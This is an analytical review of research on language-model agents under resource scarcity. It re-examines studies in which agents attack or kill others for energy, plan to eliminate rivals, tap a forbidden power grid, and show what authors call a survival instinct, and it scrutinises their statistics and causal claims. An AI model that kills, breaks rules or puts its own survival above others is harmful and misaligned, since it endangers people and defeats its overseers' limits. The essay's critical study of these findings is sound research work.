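Agents run by five of the eight models never attacked, even when they were a few steps from death. In many trials, the two agents searched for food together until both starved. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents usually gave energy away, averaging a little over two gifts per trial. A gift of 5 units lengthens one agent's life by as much as it shortens the other's, so giving could not save the pair.

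The percentages refer to trials, and each trial has two agents that could attack. If a trial counts when either agent attacks, and both are equally and independently likely to do so, a rate of 83.3 per cent means that each agent attacks with a probability of about 59 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent means a probability of about 29 per cent.

### How much six trials can show

The paper doesn't state the number of trials for each model and prompt, but it was almost certainly six. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, and the average numbers of gifts also suggest six trials. Under the "game" prompt, for example, GPT-4.1-mini's agents shared in 16.7 per cent of trials, with an average of 2.83 gifts and a standard deviation of 6.94. Six trials give exactly those values if there were 17 gifts in one trial and none in the other five.

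GPT-4o's attack rate of 83.3 per cent is then five trials out of six. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit that result reasonably well, is about 44 to 97 per cent. For the Gemini models, which attacked in three of six trials, it is about 19 to 81 per cent. A model that never attacked in six trials could still have an underlying rate of up to about 39 per cent.

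These trials also do not establish that the "game" sentence reduces attacks, although an effect is plausible. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Across all eight models, there were attacks in 11 of 48 trials without the sentence and in 4 of 48 with it, and the corresponding probability is about 9 per cent.

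The evidence for a difference between models is stronger. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and GPT-4.1 in none, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 1.5 per cent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since comparing eight models will turn up some large gaps by luck. Sixty trials per model would resolve most of the uncertainty. If GPT-4o still attacked in five out of six, the interval for its attack rate would narrow to about 72 to 91 per cent.

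The two-agent test has no condition with plenty of food, however, so more trials of the same kind would not show the effect of scarcity. Masumori and Ikegami accurately describe the attack rates as arising under extreme scarcity, but a reader may easily take this to mean that scarcity caused them. GPT-4o's agents also attacked in the crowded runs, where food grew back. Those runs differ from the test in the number of agents, their energy and their distance from one another, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of scarcity. A proper control would keep the two agents side by side and give them 200 units of energy each, or food within view. Experiments by other researchers that compare several levels of supply are better evidence on whether scarcity causes attacks.

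### Larger models were not consistently more aggressive

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive and that the problem may grow as AI systems become more sophisticated. Their table gives little support for this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models when discussing another experiment, never attacked.

The eight models form four pairs, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same developer. GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4o-mini did not, which fits the claim. In each of the other three pairs, both models had the same attack rate under the standard prompt: zero for the GPT-4.1 and Claude pairs, and 50 per cent for the Gemini pair. The developer seems to matter more than the size, but this is a guess because each model had only six trials.

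Models from different developers also behaved very differently in a demonstration by the company Emergence AI, which let them run simulated societies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Claude Achieves Full Survival and Zero Crime*, the company recorded no crimes in the world run by Claude, 2 with GPT-5 Mini, 183 with Grok 4.1 Fast and 683 with Gemini. These are the company's own figures, and a "crime" need not be an attack. A higher crime count also did not mean more deaths, since all of Gemini's agents were alive after 15 days, while the ten agents in Grok's world were gone after about four days.

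### A survival instinct or a familiar story

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to the text the models learned from. When people write about decisions, resources and conflict, they describe how to stay alive, and a model that learns to predict such writing may pick up rules for survival. On this view, the agents have a survival instinct that nobody programmed, and a threat to their existence triggers it.

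A rival explanation also starts from human text but does not assume an instinct. The model may simply be continuing a story. The prompt describes a dying character, a neighbour and a way to kill for energy, and then asks for the character's feelings. Many stories begin this way, and in a good number of them somebody attacks. The messages sent with the attacks would fit such a story. One agent apologised before it struck, and another wrote "No hard feelings."

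The two explanations predict different effects of wording. If a model has learned to protect its agent's life, it should behave much the same whenever the danger is the same, however the prompt describes it. If it is continuing a story, changing the genre should change its behavior even when the rules stay the same.

The "game" sentence is a test of this kind, and the result seems to support the story. Masumori and Ikegami argue instead that, because GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt mentioned a game, its attacks under the standard prompt may reflect a real survival instinct rather than strategic play. The drop in attacks is evidence against the idea that the model attacked to win a game, but it is consistent with the story, because a grim tale of survival and a friendly game are both familiar kinds of text that call for different behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in three of six trials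 with each prompt, which fits a stable tendency, but six trials per prompt are too few to rule out a large change.

In preliminary experiments, Masumori and Ikegami also replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and found similar behaviour, so the word "kill" alone is unlikely to have been responsible. With all three wordings, the agent still read that attacking would bring it energy, and the rest of the scenario was unchanged. A stronger test would keep the payoffs but remove the dramatic framing. Agents might hold points instead of energy, leave the simulation instead of dying, and not be asked about their feelings. If GPT-4o still took its neighbour's last points at the same rate, the dramatic framing would be a poor explanation for the attacks.

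Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that the models have a general survival instinct. An agent had to fetch a treasure within 20 steps, and the prompt warned that the path led through poison that would soon kill it. If the models that killed to survive strongly tended to preserve themselves, they should have been the ones to refuse.

Only GPT-4o fits that pattern. It carried out the task in a third of the trials when the path was poisoned and in all of them when it was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of its starvation trials, crossed the poison every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in five trials out of six. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, yet they usually refused to cross. Avoiding death and killing to avoid death therefore appear to be separate behaviours in these models. The comparison is imperfect because only the treasure task contains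 an instruction, and a model may obey an instruction that goes against its other tendencies.

Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or "sophisticated pattern matching". They are less cautious in their results section, where they write of evidence for genuine survival instincts.

### Attacking from a position of strength

Starving agents appear to attack out of need, but an agent may also attack because it is likely to win. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (2026), Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues looked for this second motive in 135 runs of a larger Sugarscape. Each run began with 50 agents and lasted up to 200 steps. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that never attacked in the starvation test.

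Attacking is dangerous in this version. Each fighter's strength is its store of sugar plus a random number between 0 and 1, and the stronger one takes everything while the other dies. An attacker with at least one unit less than its target therefore cannot win. The prompt includes the rule that the winner takes all and the loser dies, but not how the program decides the winner. Agents can see their own sugar but not their neighbours'.

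To judge whether an attack made sense, Moroni and colleagues calculated what it would bring on average:

Expected gain = P(win) × target's sugar − P(lose) × attacker's sugar

The researchers counted an attack as worthwhile if the agent stood to gain more sugar from it than from the best free cell it could see. In an invented example, an agent has 40 units, its neighbour has 30 and the best free cell holds 3. The agent is certain to win 30 by attacking, so the attack is worthwhile. If the neighbour has 50, an agent that attacks is certain to die and lose its 40 units.

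Agents stood next to a neighbour on 376,419 occasions. They attacked 1.41 per cent of the time when an attack was worthwhile and 1.03 per cent of the time when it was not. The attack rate was highest, at about 2.6 per cent, for agents with over 100 units more than their neighbour. It fell to 0.8 per cent for agents that were slightly poorer than their neighbour, then rose to 1.5 per cent for those more than 100 units poorer, which were bound to lose. Overall, attackers won 58.5 per cent of their fights.

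Moroni and colleagues suggest that the agents behave as if they could estimate a neighbour's strength, perhaps from their memory of earlier fights. A simpler possibility is that agents, which know their own wealth, attack more readily when they are rich. They would then usually be richer than their targets without having estimated anything. One could check this by comparing the attack rates of agents with equal stores of sugar, some beside richer neighbours and some beside poorer ones. If the rates were the same, the agents would be responding only to their own wealth.

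The way the study counts occasions may also contribute to the pattern. The count includes every agent at every step, but while an agent is walking to a distant cell, the program does not prompt the model for a new decision, so the agent cannot choose to attack anyone it passes. Older agents, which have usually saved a lot of sugar, mostly stand still, and the model makes a new decision for them at each step. They therefore get more chances to attack for the same time spent beside a neighbour. This would help to explain why the rate per occasion was highest for agents with a large lead in sugar, even though attacks as a share of the model's decisions fell with age, from 5 or 6 per cent among the youngest agents to about 2 per cent among the oldest.

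The paper's statistical test gives odds of less than one in 10²⁶ that the difference between worthwhile and other attacks is due to chance. The test treats all the occasions as independent, although many involve the same two agents on successive steps. A comparison between whole runs would give a more realistic figure. The difference may well be real, but it is small, and nearly half of the attacks were not worthwhile.

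These rates also look much lower than those in the starvation test, partly because they are rates per occasion rather than per trial. If two agents stood side by side for 20 steps and each attacked with a probability of 1.2 per cent per step, about 38 per cent of such trials would include at least one attack. Moroni and colleagues regard their low rates as consistent with the absence of attacks by GPT-4o-mini in the earlier test. They may be right, but the two kinds of rate are not directly comparable.

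### A hint that failed and a minus sign that may have worked

That simulation mainly tested whether agents would spare their relatives. Each agent has a number between −1 and 1, which the prompt calls a gene, and its children inherit the number with small changes. The prompt tells agents that the more two agents' genes differ, the more aggressive they are towards each other. This is a far more direct hint than anything in Masumori and Ikegami's prompt.

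The difference between agents' genes had almost no effect on their decisions to attack, explaining less than 0.1 per cent of the variation. If GPT-4o-mini were simply acting out what its prompt suggests, neighbours with dissimilar genes should have fought much more often.

Agents attacked neighbours with a gene near −1 on 2.01 per cent of occasions and those with a gene near +1 on 1.35 per cent. The sign has no meaning in the rules, and neighbours with strongly negative genes were harder to beat than average. Moroni and colleagues think the model may associate negative numbers with threat. If they are right, a minus sign changed the attack rate by at least as much as the prospect of a profitable fight did.

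The two results make the story explanation more plausible, since incidental features of a prompt may well influence attacks. They also make it less useful, because a researcher cannot tell from reading a prompt which features will do so. Moroni and colleagues also varied the supply of sugar and found that attacks were somewhat rarer where it was plentiful. All these results come from a single model that attacks less often than some others.

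### Selfish agents that attacked their own type

In the experiments so far, agents had no instructions about whom to care for. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, put such instructions in the prompt and observed which kinds of agents survived. They used GPT-5-mini to simulate a small band of hunter-gatherers who can collect plants, hunt animals, have children, give one another health points, rob and fight.

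Each run starts with two agents of each of four types. Universal agents care about everyone and never use violence. Reciprocal agents care about those who would care back, and kin-focused agents care only about their family. Selfish agents care about nobody, not even their own children, and their prompt describes them as "willing to lie, steal, manipulate, or fight if necessary". In most runs, the agents can see one another's type.

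Zhou and colleagues saw agents kill one another, though rarely, in the four of 20 runs that had half the usual resources. In the one case they describe in detail, a selfish agent attacked the other selfish agent without provocation at step 2 and reduced its health from 20 points to 14. The attacker's recorded reasoning was that an agent of its own type was the most dangerous because the two would compete to reproduce. It attacked again in later rounds. The victim never hit back and kept trying to arrange hunts with the other agents, which ignored it. A kin-focused agent killed the victim at step 10. Five steps later, that agent and a reciprocal one killed the original attacker, which by then had no possible ally.

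Zhou and colleagues call this self-purging and treat it as emergent, because the prompt has no instruction for selfish agents to attack each other. The model does choose the target itself, but its readiness to fight isn't emergent, because the prompt explicitly permits fighting. The form in which agents record their memories adds to this readiness. It has entries for enemies and plans of retaliation, and its instructions include fighting someone "to death" as a possible goal. Agents must fill it in at every step, so they are constantly reminded of conflict.

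The attack was also a poor choice for a selfish agent. The attacker loses 1 health point with each attempt and gains nothing, while a successful blow takes 6 points from the target. Between equally strong agents, a blow succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the target does not recover between blows, killing an agent with 20 points takes four successful blows, or nearly seven attempts on average, and the attacker loses about a third of its starting health.

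The attacker gets only a share of the benefit. In a band of eight agents, one death leaves more food for all seven survivors, six of which spent nothing on the attack. An agent that cared only about itself would do better to let others fight. It would also do better to rob than to kill, because under the prompt's rules a robber spends 1 point to try and takes 3 if it succeeds, an average gain of 0.8 points per attempt.

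Selfish agents or their descendants were still alive at the end of one of the four scarce runs and two of the eight normal ones, a quarter in both cases. These counts do not support the argument by Zhou and colleagues that self-purging helps to explain why selfish agents fail so completely when resources are scarce. The kin-focused agents did much worse under scarcity, surviving in six of the eight normal runs but none of the four scarce ones.

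A reciprocal agent in the same run also planned to kill. At the first step, it proposed that the others gain strength and then eliminate both selfish agents. Its prompt describes it as fair, caring and trustworthy towards its allies and never mentions violence. However, it instructs the agent to do whatever most benefits its group in the long run, and the labels showed which two agents were outside that group.

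## Whether scarcity itself makes the difference

Masumori and Ikegami's starvation test could not show that scarcity causes aggression. To show that, a researcher has to vary the supply, keep everything else the same, and run each supply level enough times to distinguish an effect from chance. Leibo and colleagues did this with reinforcement learners by changing how fast apples regrow, but few studies of language models have done it.

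*Survival Games* (2025), for instance, puts a robot run by a language model in a world with two simulated humans and very little food, and looks for theft, deception and neglect. The runs differ only in the prompt, which tells the robot either to keep everyone alive or to put its own survival first. Because food is scarce in every run, comparing them can test the effect of the instructions but not the effect of scarcity.

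*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that agents in a simulated market had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned message, such as a misstatement, when their stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. The ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 when other language models labelled the messages, and could then be due to chance. Low stock was not assigned at random, so the correlation doesn't show that scarcity caused the misaligned messages. Careless agents may both run out of goods and write unreliable messages.

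Even when the experimenter sets the supply, other things can change with it. In the experiments below, shortages sometimes kill agents, leaving fewer to attack, and sometimes trigger a warning in the prompt.

### Forbidden power at three levels of supply

Mohammadi and Yavari varied supply in DECIDE-SIM, their simulation with the shared battery and the forbidden power grid. An agent needs 12.5 units of power to last the 13 turns. In the scarce condition, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10. Both numbers are 15 in the moderate condition and 30 in the abundant one. Mohammadi and Yavari ran each of eleven models ten times at each supply level. The table gives the average number of times per run that the four agents together tapped the grid.

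| Model | Abundant | Moderate | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
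| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first three models clearly tapped more as power became scarcer. DeepSeek's distilled model tapped most at the middle level of supply, and most of the others show no clear trend. Mohammadi and Yavari count five models as sensitive to supply, including Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, but the evidence for including it is weak. Its average and standard deviation in the scarce condition imply that it tapped in only three of the ten runs, with seven of its nine taps in a single run.

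The agents' need for power doesn't explain well why they tapped the grid. Averaged over all eleven models, taps rose from 11.2 in the abundant condition to 13.4 in the moderate one and 14.4 in the scarce one. About two thirds of the increase thus came between the abundant and moderate conditions, where every agent could survive by doing nothing. In the scarce condition, an agent is 2.5 units short and one tap yields 10, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents tapped nine times each. These models may be responding to a low number in their status report without working out how much they need.

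The status report also warns an agent that it is in a "personal crisis" when its power drops below 5 units. An idle agent gets this warning after six turns in the scarce condition, after eleven in the moderate one, and never in the abundant one. The warning can't explain why the heaviest users of the grid relied on it so much, since an agent that goes straight there never runs that low, but it could have affected the other agents.

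Scarcity did not lead every model to misconduct. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, and in the scarce condition only 45 per cent of its agents survived. All four agents could have survived by drawing 2.5 units each from the battery. Agents hardly ever gave each other power at any level of supply, so scarcity did not produce much cooperation either.

The prompt could matter more than the supply. Mohammadi and Yavari added two sentences to the prompt saying that the agent feels guilt after tapping the grid and connection when it gives or receives power. In the scarce condition, this cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps from 36.0 to 8.5, whereas tripling the supply without the sentences only cut them to 24.7. Supply still mattered when the sentences were included. Qwen 2.5 72B then tapped 1.8 times per run with abundant power and 20.8 times with scarce power, so the instruction was much less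 effective under scarcity.

For a few models, then, this is good evidence that scarcity increases rule-breaking, though not aggression between competitors.

### A peak in trade, and perhaps in attacks

Pasichnyk's grid world does allow attacks on competitors. In the main series of runs, he raised the amount of food each agent uses per turn. All 16 agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He reports that trade follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, an idea from psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. The rates in the table below are calculated from his counts.

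| Food used per turn | Actions by all agents | Attacks | Attacks per 100 actions | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 648 | 76 | 11.7 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 2 (second run) | about 740 | 85 | 11.5 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 537 | 63 | 11.7 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 419 | 61 | 14.6 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 308 | 39 | 12.7 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 201 | 19 | 9.5 | 8 | 4.0 |

The number of attacks falls steadily as food gets scarcer, but mostly because the agents die sooner and have less time to attack. As a share of actions, attacks stay level at first, peak at an upkeep of 5 and then drop. The peak is small. If every action were independent, a gap as large as that between 11.7 and 14.6 per cent would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time, and assuming independence makes the result look firmer than it is.

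Trade peaks at an upkeep of 5, whether measured by total count or per action. The total count is about as low under extreme pressure as under mild pressure, but the rate per action, which accounts for deaths, is more than twice as high under extreme pressure. Surviving agents therefore kept trading when food was very short, and the total was low because there were fewer of them and they had less time.

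Each upkeep level above 2 has only one run, and individual runs can vary a lot. Two earlier test runs with an upkeep of 2 and the same number of food and token sites produced 37 trades and 4 trades. That gap is wider than the curve's full range of 8 to 29. The test runs used an older version of the program and may have differed in other settings. Pasichnyk takes the close match between the two main runs at an upkeep of 2 as a sign of low variation, but those runs had the same random seed, which could have made them more alike.

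Food is short at every level of the main series, but an earlier sweep includes a case in which agents needed no food. With eight food sites, there were 6 attacks when agents used no food, 16 when they used one unit per turn, and 22 when they used two. Pasichnyk then made agents use more food per turn and also removed food sites, and attacks rose to 35 before falling to 10 or fewer. Both changes made food scarcer, so the sweep suggests that attacks first rise with scarcity and later fall. The fall may have causes other than hunger, because fewer agents survived and Pasichnyk also removed sites that supply tokens, and each attack uses one.

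He also reports that aggression disappeared when agents competed to reproduce instead of to survive. In this run, eight "providers" could propose to eight "choosers", which accepted or refused. There were 17 attempts to reproduce, three offspring and no attacks, compared with 76 attacks in a survival run with the same upkeep. Since the upkeep was the same, the comparison does not test scarcity. It also relies on a single run of a different version of the program, with a smaller grid, fewer turns, and new actions for sending messages and reproducing. Agents also needed tokens to reproduce, so the tokens they gave up in an attack were more valuable. Running the new program several times with reproduction switched off would show whether reproduction contributed to the lack of attacks.

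According to the abstract, all agents survive under this kind of pressure, but 7 of the run's 19 agents had died by the end. No agent attacked another, so these 7 probably starved.

### Half as many jobs

In *The Energy Society*, five agents answer exam questions to earn energy and spend it on every word they generate. The agents run on five different small models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers cut jobs per round from 12 to 6 and ran each version with the same five random seeds, once with a competitive goal (maximise your own energy) and once with a cooperative one (maximise the group's).

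When two agents choose the same job, they have to share the reward. Such collisions rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run with the competitive goal and from 8.6 to 10.0 with the cooperative one. With only five runs per version and a lot of variation between them, chance could explain either increase. Some increase is also unavoidable, because three agents picking jobs at random would collide nearly twice as often with six jobs as with twelve. Both increases were smaller than that, so the agents did not become worse at avoiding each other.

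Donations depended on the goal much more than on the number of jobs. Competitive agents donated nothing at either level. Among cooperative agents, the share of actions spent on donating fell for one model, rose for two and stayed the same for two.

Two of the smaller models even did better with fewer jobs under the cooperative goal. Qwen3.5-4B's earnings rose from 0.86 to 1.28 units of energy per unit spent. It spent less energy deciding what to do, perhaps because a shorter list takes less reasoning, and it solved more hard jobs. Shortening the list therefore reduced the agents' energy use as well as their opportunities, so it is an imperfect way to impose scarcity. A cleaner method would keep twelve jobs and halve the rewards.

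The simulation allowed a form of attack only in a separate experiment with twelve jobs, not in the version where jobs were scarce. An agent could pay 10 units to make a job worthless to anyone who took it. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in five runs, and only with the competitive goal. Nobody has yet tested whether these agents would sabotage jobs when jobs are scarce.

### How much there is for each agent

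In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where language-model agents forage, reproduce and leave objects for others to use, agents were more aggressive and territorial when food was abundant than in the other resource conditions. They coordinated more under moderate scarcity. Abundance may have led to more aggression because well-fed agents reproduce and crowd each other. If so, the total amount of food is a poor measure of how much is available to each agent.

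Comparing supply with need also helps explain the other results. In DECIDE-SIM, the power supply is three times what the four agents need in the abundant condition, one and a half times in the moderate one, and exactly enough in the "scarce" one. In Pasichnyk's main series, even the mildest level supplies less than the agents need. The two experiments cover different ranges, so a rise in one doesn't contradict a peak in the other. The Energy Society has no fixed need, but even its scarce version offers six jobs for five agents, so each can have its own.

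An experiment about scarcity should therefore include resource levels above and below the point where there is just enough for everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* has control conditions for this, one with abundance and one where demand equals the yield.

### Seven agents and up to six places

Johnson varied the ratio of capacity to population directly, giving seven agents between one and six places. If there were enough places for every agent that requested one, each agent that made a request gained a point and each agent that held back lost a point. If too many agents requested a place, the resource overloaded and the scores were reversed.

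To judge how well the agents do, Johnson compares them with coin-flippers. If there are C places and N agents, each coin-flipper asks with probability C/N, so that on average demand equals capacity. With two places and seven agents, the probability is 2/7, and an overload happens when three or more ask:

P(nobody asks) = (5/7)⁷ ≈ 0.095

P(one asks) = 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ ≈ 0.266

P(two ask) = 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.319

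These add up to about 0.68, so coin-flippers overload the resource in about 32 per cent of rounds.

The other agents act on their language models' forecasts. If a forecast gives a probability f that demand will fit the capacity, an agent with disposition p, a number between 0 and 1, asks for a place with probability

p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

If f is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and asks 80 per cent of the time, while an agent with p = 0 acts against it and asks 20 per cent. In the more advanced populations, the agents run on different models and adjust p as they go. In the most advanced one, they also join "tribes" of agents with a similar p.

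Johnson ran each of these populations 20 times for 500 rounds at every capacity. The diverse, adapting agents caused more overloads than the coin-flippers below a ratio of about 0.5 and fewer above it, with almost none when places were plentiful. The crossover came at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. Tribes reduced overload when places were scarce (by about 12 percentage points with two places) and slightly increased it when places were plentiful.

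Johnson explains the crossover by the size of the tribes. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a loner, and overload becomes rare once a group fits within the capacity. A simpler comparison gives a similar crossover without any groups. Suppose that all seven agents flip a fair coin whatever the capacity:

| Places | Overload if each asks with probability C/7 | Overload if each asks with probability 1/2 |
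|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse than Johnson's baseline up to three places and better from four, so it also crosses over near a ratio of 0.5. With a single place, the fair coin overloads it in 94 per cent of rounds, close to the tribal agents' 91.5 per cent. Johnson notes that even when places were plentiful, only three or four of the tribal agents asked for one on average. Much of the crossover may therefore occur because agents don't adjust their average demand to the capacity, and tribes may only change how far demand swings around that average.

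The baseline has an advantage when places are scarce because its designer based its rule on the correct ratio of places to agents. When places are plentiful, the same rule makes the baseline's coin-flipping agents request them more often, so they still overload the resource in about a third of rounds. Johnson's advice that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical, cheap software only works if that ratio is built into the software. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst of all under scarcity.

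He also reports that some individuals benefit from the collective failure. When the resource has one place, agents in tribes that follow their forecasts win 84 per cent of rounds. But the resource is overloaded in more than nine rounds out of ten, and the agents that hold back win those rounds, so they score points for staying away and hardly ever get the resource.

The experiment is a limited guide to today's AI agents. Its models have 124 to 410 million parameters, about the size of the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and they only forecast numbers. A rule in the code creates the tribes by setting when agents leave a group and which one they join, so the results don't show that agents would form groups on their own.

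### Commercial models in the same game

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave a similar problem to larger models, which knew the capacity and the number of players and were told to make the winning choice as often as possible. The 43 experiments used three or four agents and one or two places. With four agents and two places, large models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 per cent. Agents choosing by coin flip would overload it 31.25 per cent of the time (5 cases out of 16).

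Johnson cites this as evidence that more capable models do worse. Mori and Johnson are more careful, noting that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the experiment added randomness to the agents' choices. They give no confidence intervals for the two figures.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 per cent overload rate. An overload occurs only when at least three of the four agents ask for the resource, so the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in a cluster of 42 whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6 per cent of rounds on average. The cluster's average would have to be higher than that even if the other 23 members never took part in one. If both figures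 describe the same runs, at least one is almost certainly wrong.

The assigned personality made a large difference, even though the ratio of capacity to agents was one third in all four cases. With three agents and one place, groups of large models overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds when the prompt called them cautious, 70 per cent when it called them contrarian, 81 per cent when it told them that patterns repeat, and 89 per cent when it called them optimistic. Agents choosing at random, with average demand equal to capacity, would overload it in 26 per cent of rounds. A fair coin is a better comparison for agents told to win as often as possible, because it produces more winners per round in this version. Agents flipping one would overload the resource half the time, and three of the four groups overloaded it more often than that.

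These experiments can't show what scarcity does to large models, because capacity and group size varied along with everything else. Mori and Johnson call one of their clusters "Aggressive", but its members only ask for the resource fairly often. In both studies, an agent can crowd a rival out by asking at the same time, but it can't block, rob or remove one. To test whether attacks also depend on the ratio, a researcher would have to add a way to shut a rival out for a few rounds and repeat the runs with capacity ranging from one place to six.

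## How people and animals respond to scarcity

Some researchers have had people play games much like these simulations, and others have studied real fights over food, land and water. Their findings are an independent check on how the learned agents behaved.

### People harvesting a regrowing resource

The closest human counterpart of the commons game is an experiment by Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*. Groups of five people moved figures around a 29-by-29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. As with the apples in the commons game, regrowth depended on how many tokens remained. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens. A group that collected everything at once would get only a few more than 210, while a group that kept half the grid filled until rushing to collect the rest at the end could expect about 665.

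Before some periods, the players could chat by text. In some periods, a player could pay one token to fine another player two. The 165 people, in 33 groups, each played three periods with chat, fines or both, and three with neither. Which set came first varied by group.

Groups that began with neither option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in their second and third periods. The table shows the harvests implied by the researchers' statistical model for groups that started this way and then got one of the options.

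| Tokens collected by the group | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither chat nor fines | 289 | 279 | 269 |
| Fines only | 289 | 276 | 263 |
| Chat only | 407 | 424 | 442 |

Players used the chat to agree on when and where to harvest. They often decided that nobody would harvest for a set time so that the tokens could spread. Groups that had talked in the first half of the session kept up their harvest after the chat ended. In a later experiment by Janssen and colleagues, talking still improved results even though it was costly.

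Fines did not help on their own. Without chat, players who had been fined behaved no differently from the rest, and in 13 per cent of cases they fined someone back. Janssen and colleagues suggest that a fine without an explanation is hard to interpret, because the target cannot tell whether it was for harvesting too fast, in the wrong place or too much. When players could talk, those who were fined did slow down. But when groups that had both chat and fines lost them, their harvests fell only if players had used the fines.

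The first part of this matches the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, whose agents also ruined the resource once they could harvest quickly. Discussion also reduced overuse in the fishery of Piatti and colleagues, although the effect is much clearer among people. The result for fines seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, whose envious agents protected the orchard by fining. But an envious agent's fine took 50 points from its target, while a human player's took only two tokens. At about three fines per period, the whole group lost about nine tokens, which is too little to teach players restraint.

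The experiment can't show whether people would go on to fight over what was left, as Perolat's agents did, because nobody could remove a rival and the rules allowed fines only while tokens remained on the screen.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent game that comes closer to testing removal. Groups of four people, who could not talk to each other, received shares of a common pool, and each person chose how much to return to it with interest. When everyone received equal shares regardless of what they had returned, only 5 per cent of games reached round 40 with all four players active. When shares depended on past returns, 60 per cent of games lasted that long, but none with all four players active. Players who received little could return little and then received even less, and often only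 one person was left to look after the pool. This resembles the armed agent that kept its own part of the orchard healthy while the others went without.

Koster and colleagues also trained a program to allocate the shares. It kept 65 per cent of the games going, many with all four players, partly by excluding people often but briefly. These exclusions work like the time-outs in the commons game, except that the program aimed them at people who had returned little. No one has shown that the learned agents aimed their tagging in this way.

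### Territories by agreement

People also divide up a commons, but they can do it by talking. *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008) used a similar real-time game over three rounds, in which everyone could harvest everywhere. (A TURF is a territorial use right in a fishery.) Without communication, players quickly depleted the resource. When they could talk face to face, they informally agreed to split the space and slow the harvest.

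People who had taken part in an earlier experiment with private property made effective rules sooner, and they copied the property system they already knew. Newcomers needed one more round to reach the same level of resource use but came up with a wider variety of rules.

In a related experiment, *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (2008), players could pay to replace open access with private property, and half of them did. Group earnings were higher but less equal in the final round.

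This agrees with two findings of Perolat and colleagues, that exclusive areas protect the resource and that they can increase inequality. But the learned agents needed a weapon to establish such an area. The human players could not drive anyone out, so their territories depended on others keeping to an agreement. The learned agents could hardly have made such an agreement, because they had no way to communicate.

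### Paying to destroy a neighbour's money

None of these games varied how scarce the resource was. *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) did, in a field experiment that compared herders from two areas of shared grazing land in southern Namibia, one with much less pasture than the other. According to the 2013 working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, one area produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare and the other less than 100. The difference came from the soil, not from overgrazing. Population density was about the same in both areas, and all 120 participants belonged to the same ethnic group.

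The researchers paired participants anonymously and gave each person 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage. Each could pay one dollar to destroy five dollars of the partner's money. Both chose simultaneously and only once, so destroying money brought no material gain and could not stop the partner from doing the same.

In the area with poor pasture, 24 of 60 people (40 per cent) paid to destroy, compared with 14 of 60 (23.3 per cent) in the area with better pasture. The published summary describes this as twice as often, although the ratio is 1.7. The reported probability of getting such a difference by chance is 4 per cent, based on a one-sided test, which checks only for more destruction under scarcity. A two-sided test gives about 8 per cent.

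A larger uncertainty is that the study compared only two areas. Prediger and colleagues checked language, religion, herd size and several other characteristics, but an unmeasured difference between the areas could still account for the result. A study of ten areas with poor pasture and ten with good pasture would provide much stronger evidence, even with the same number of people.

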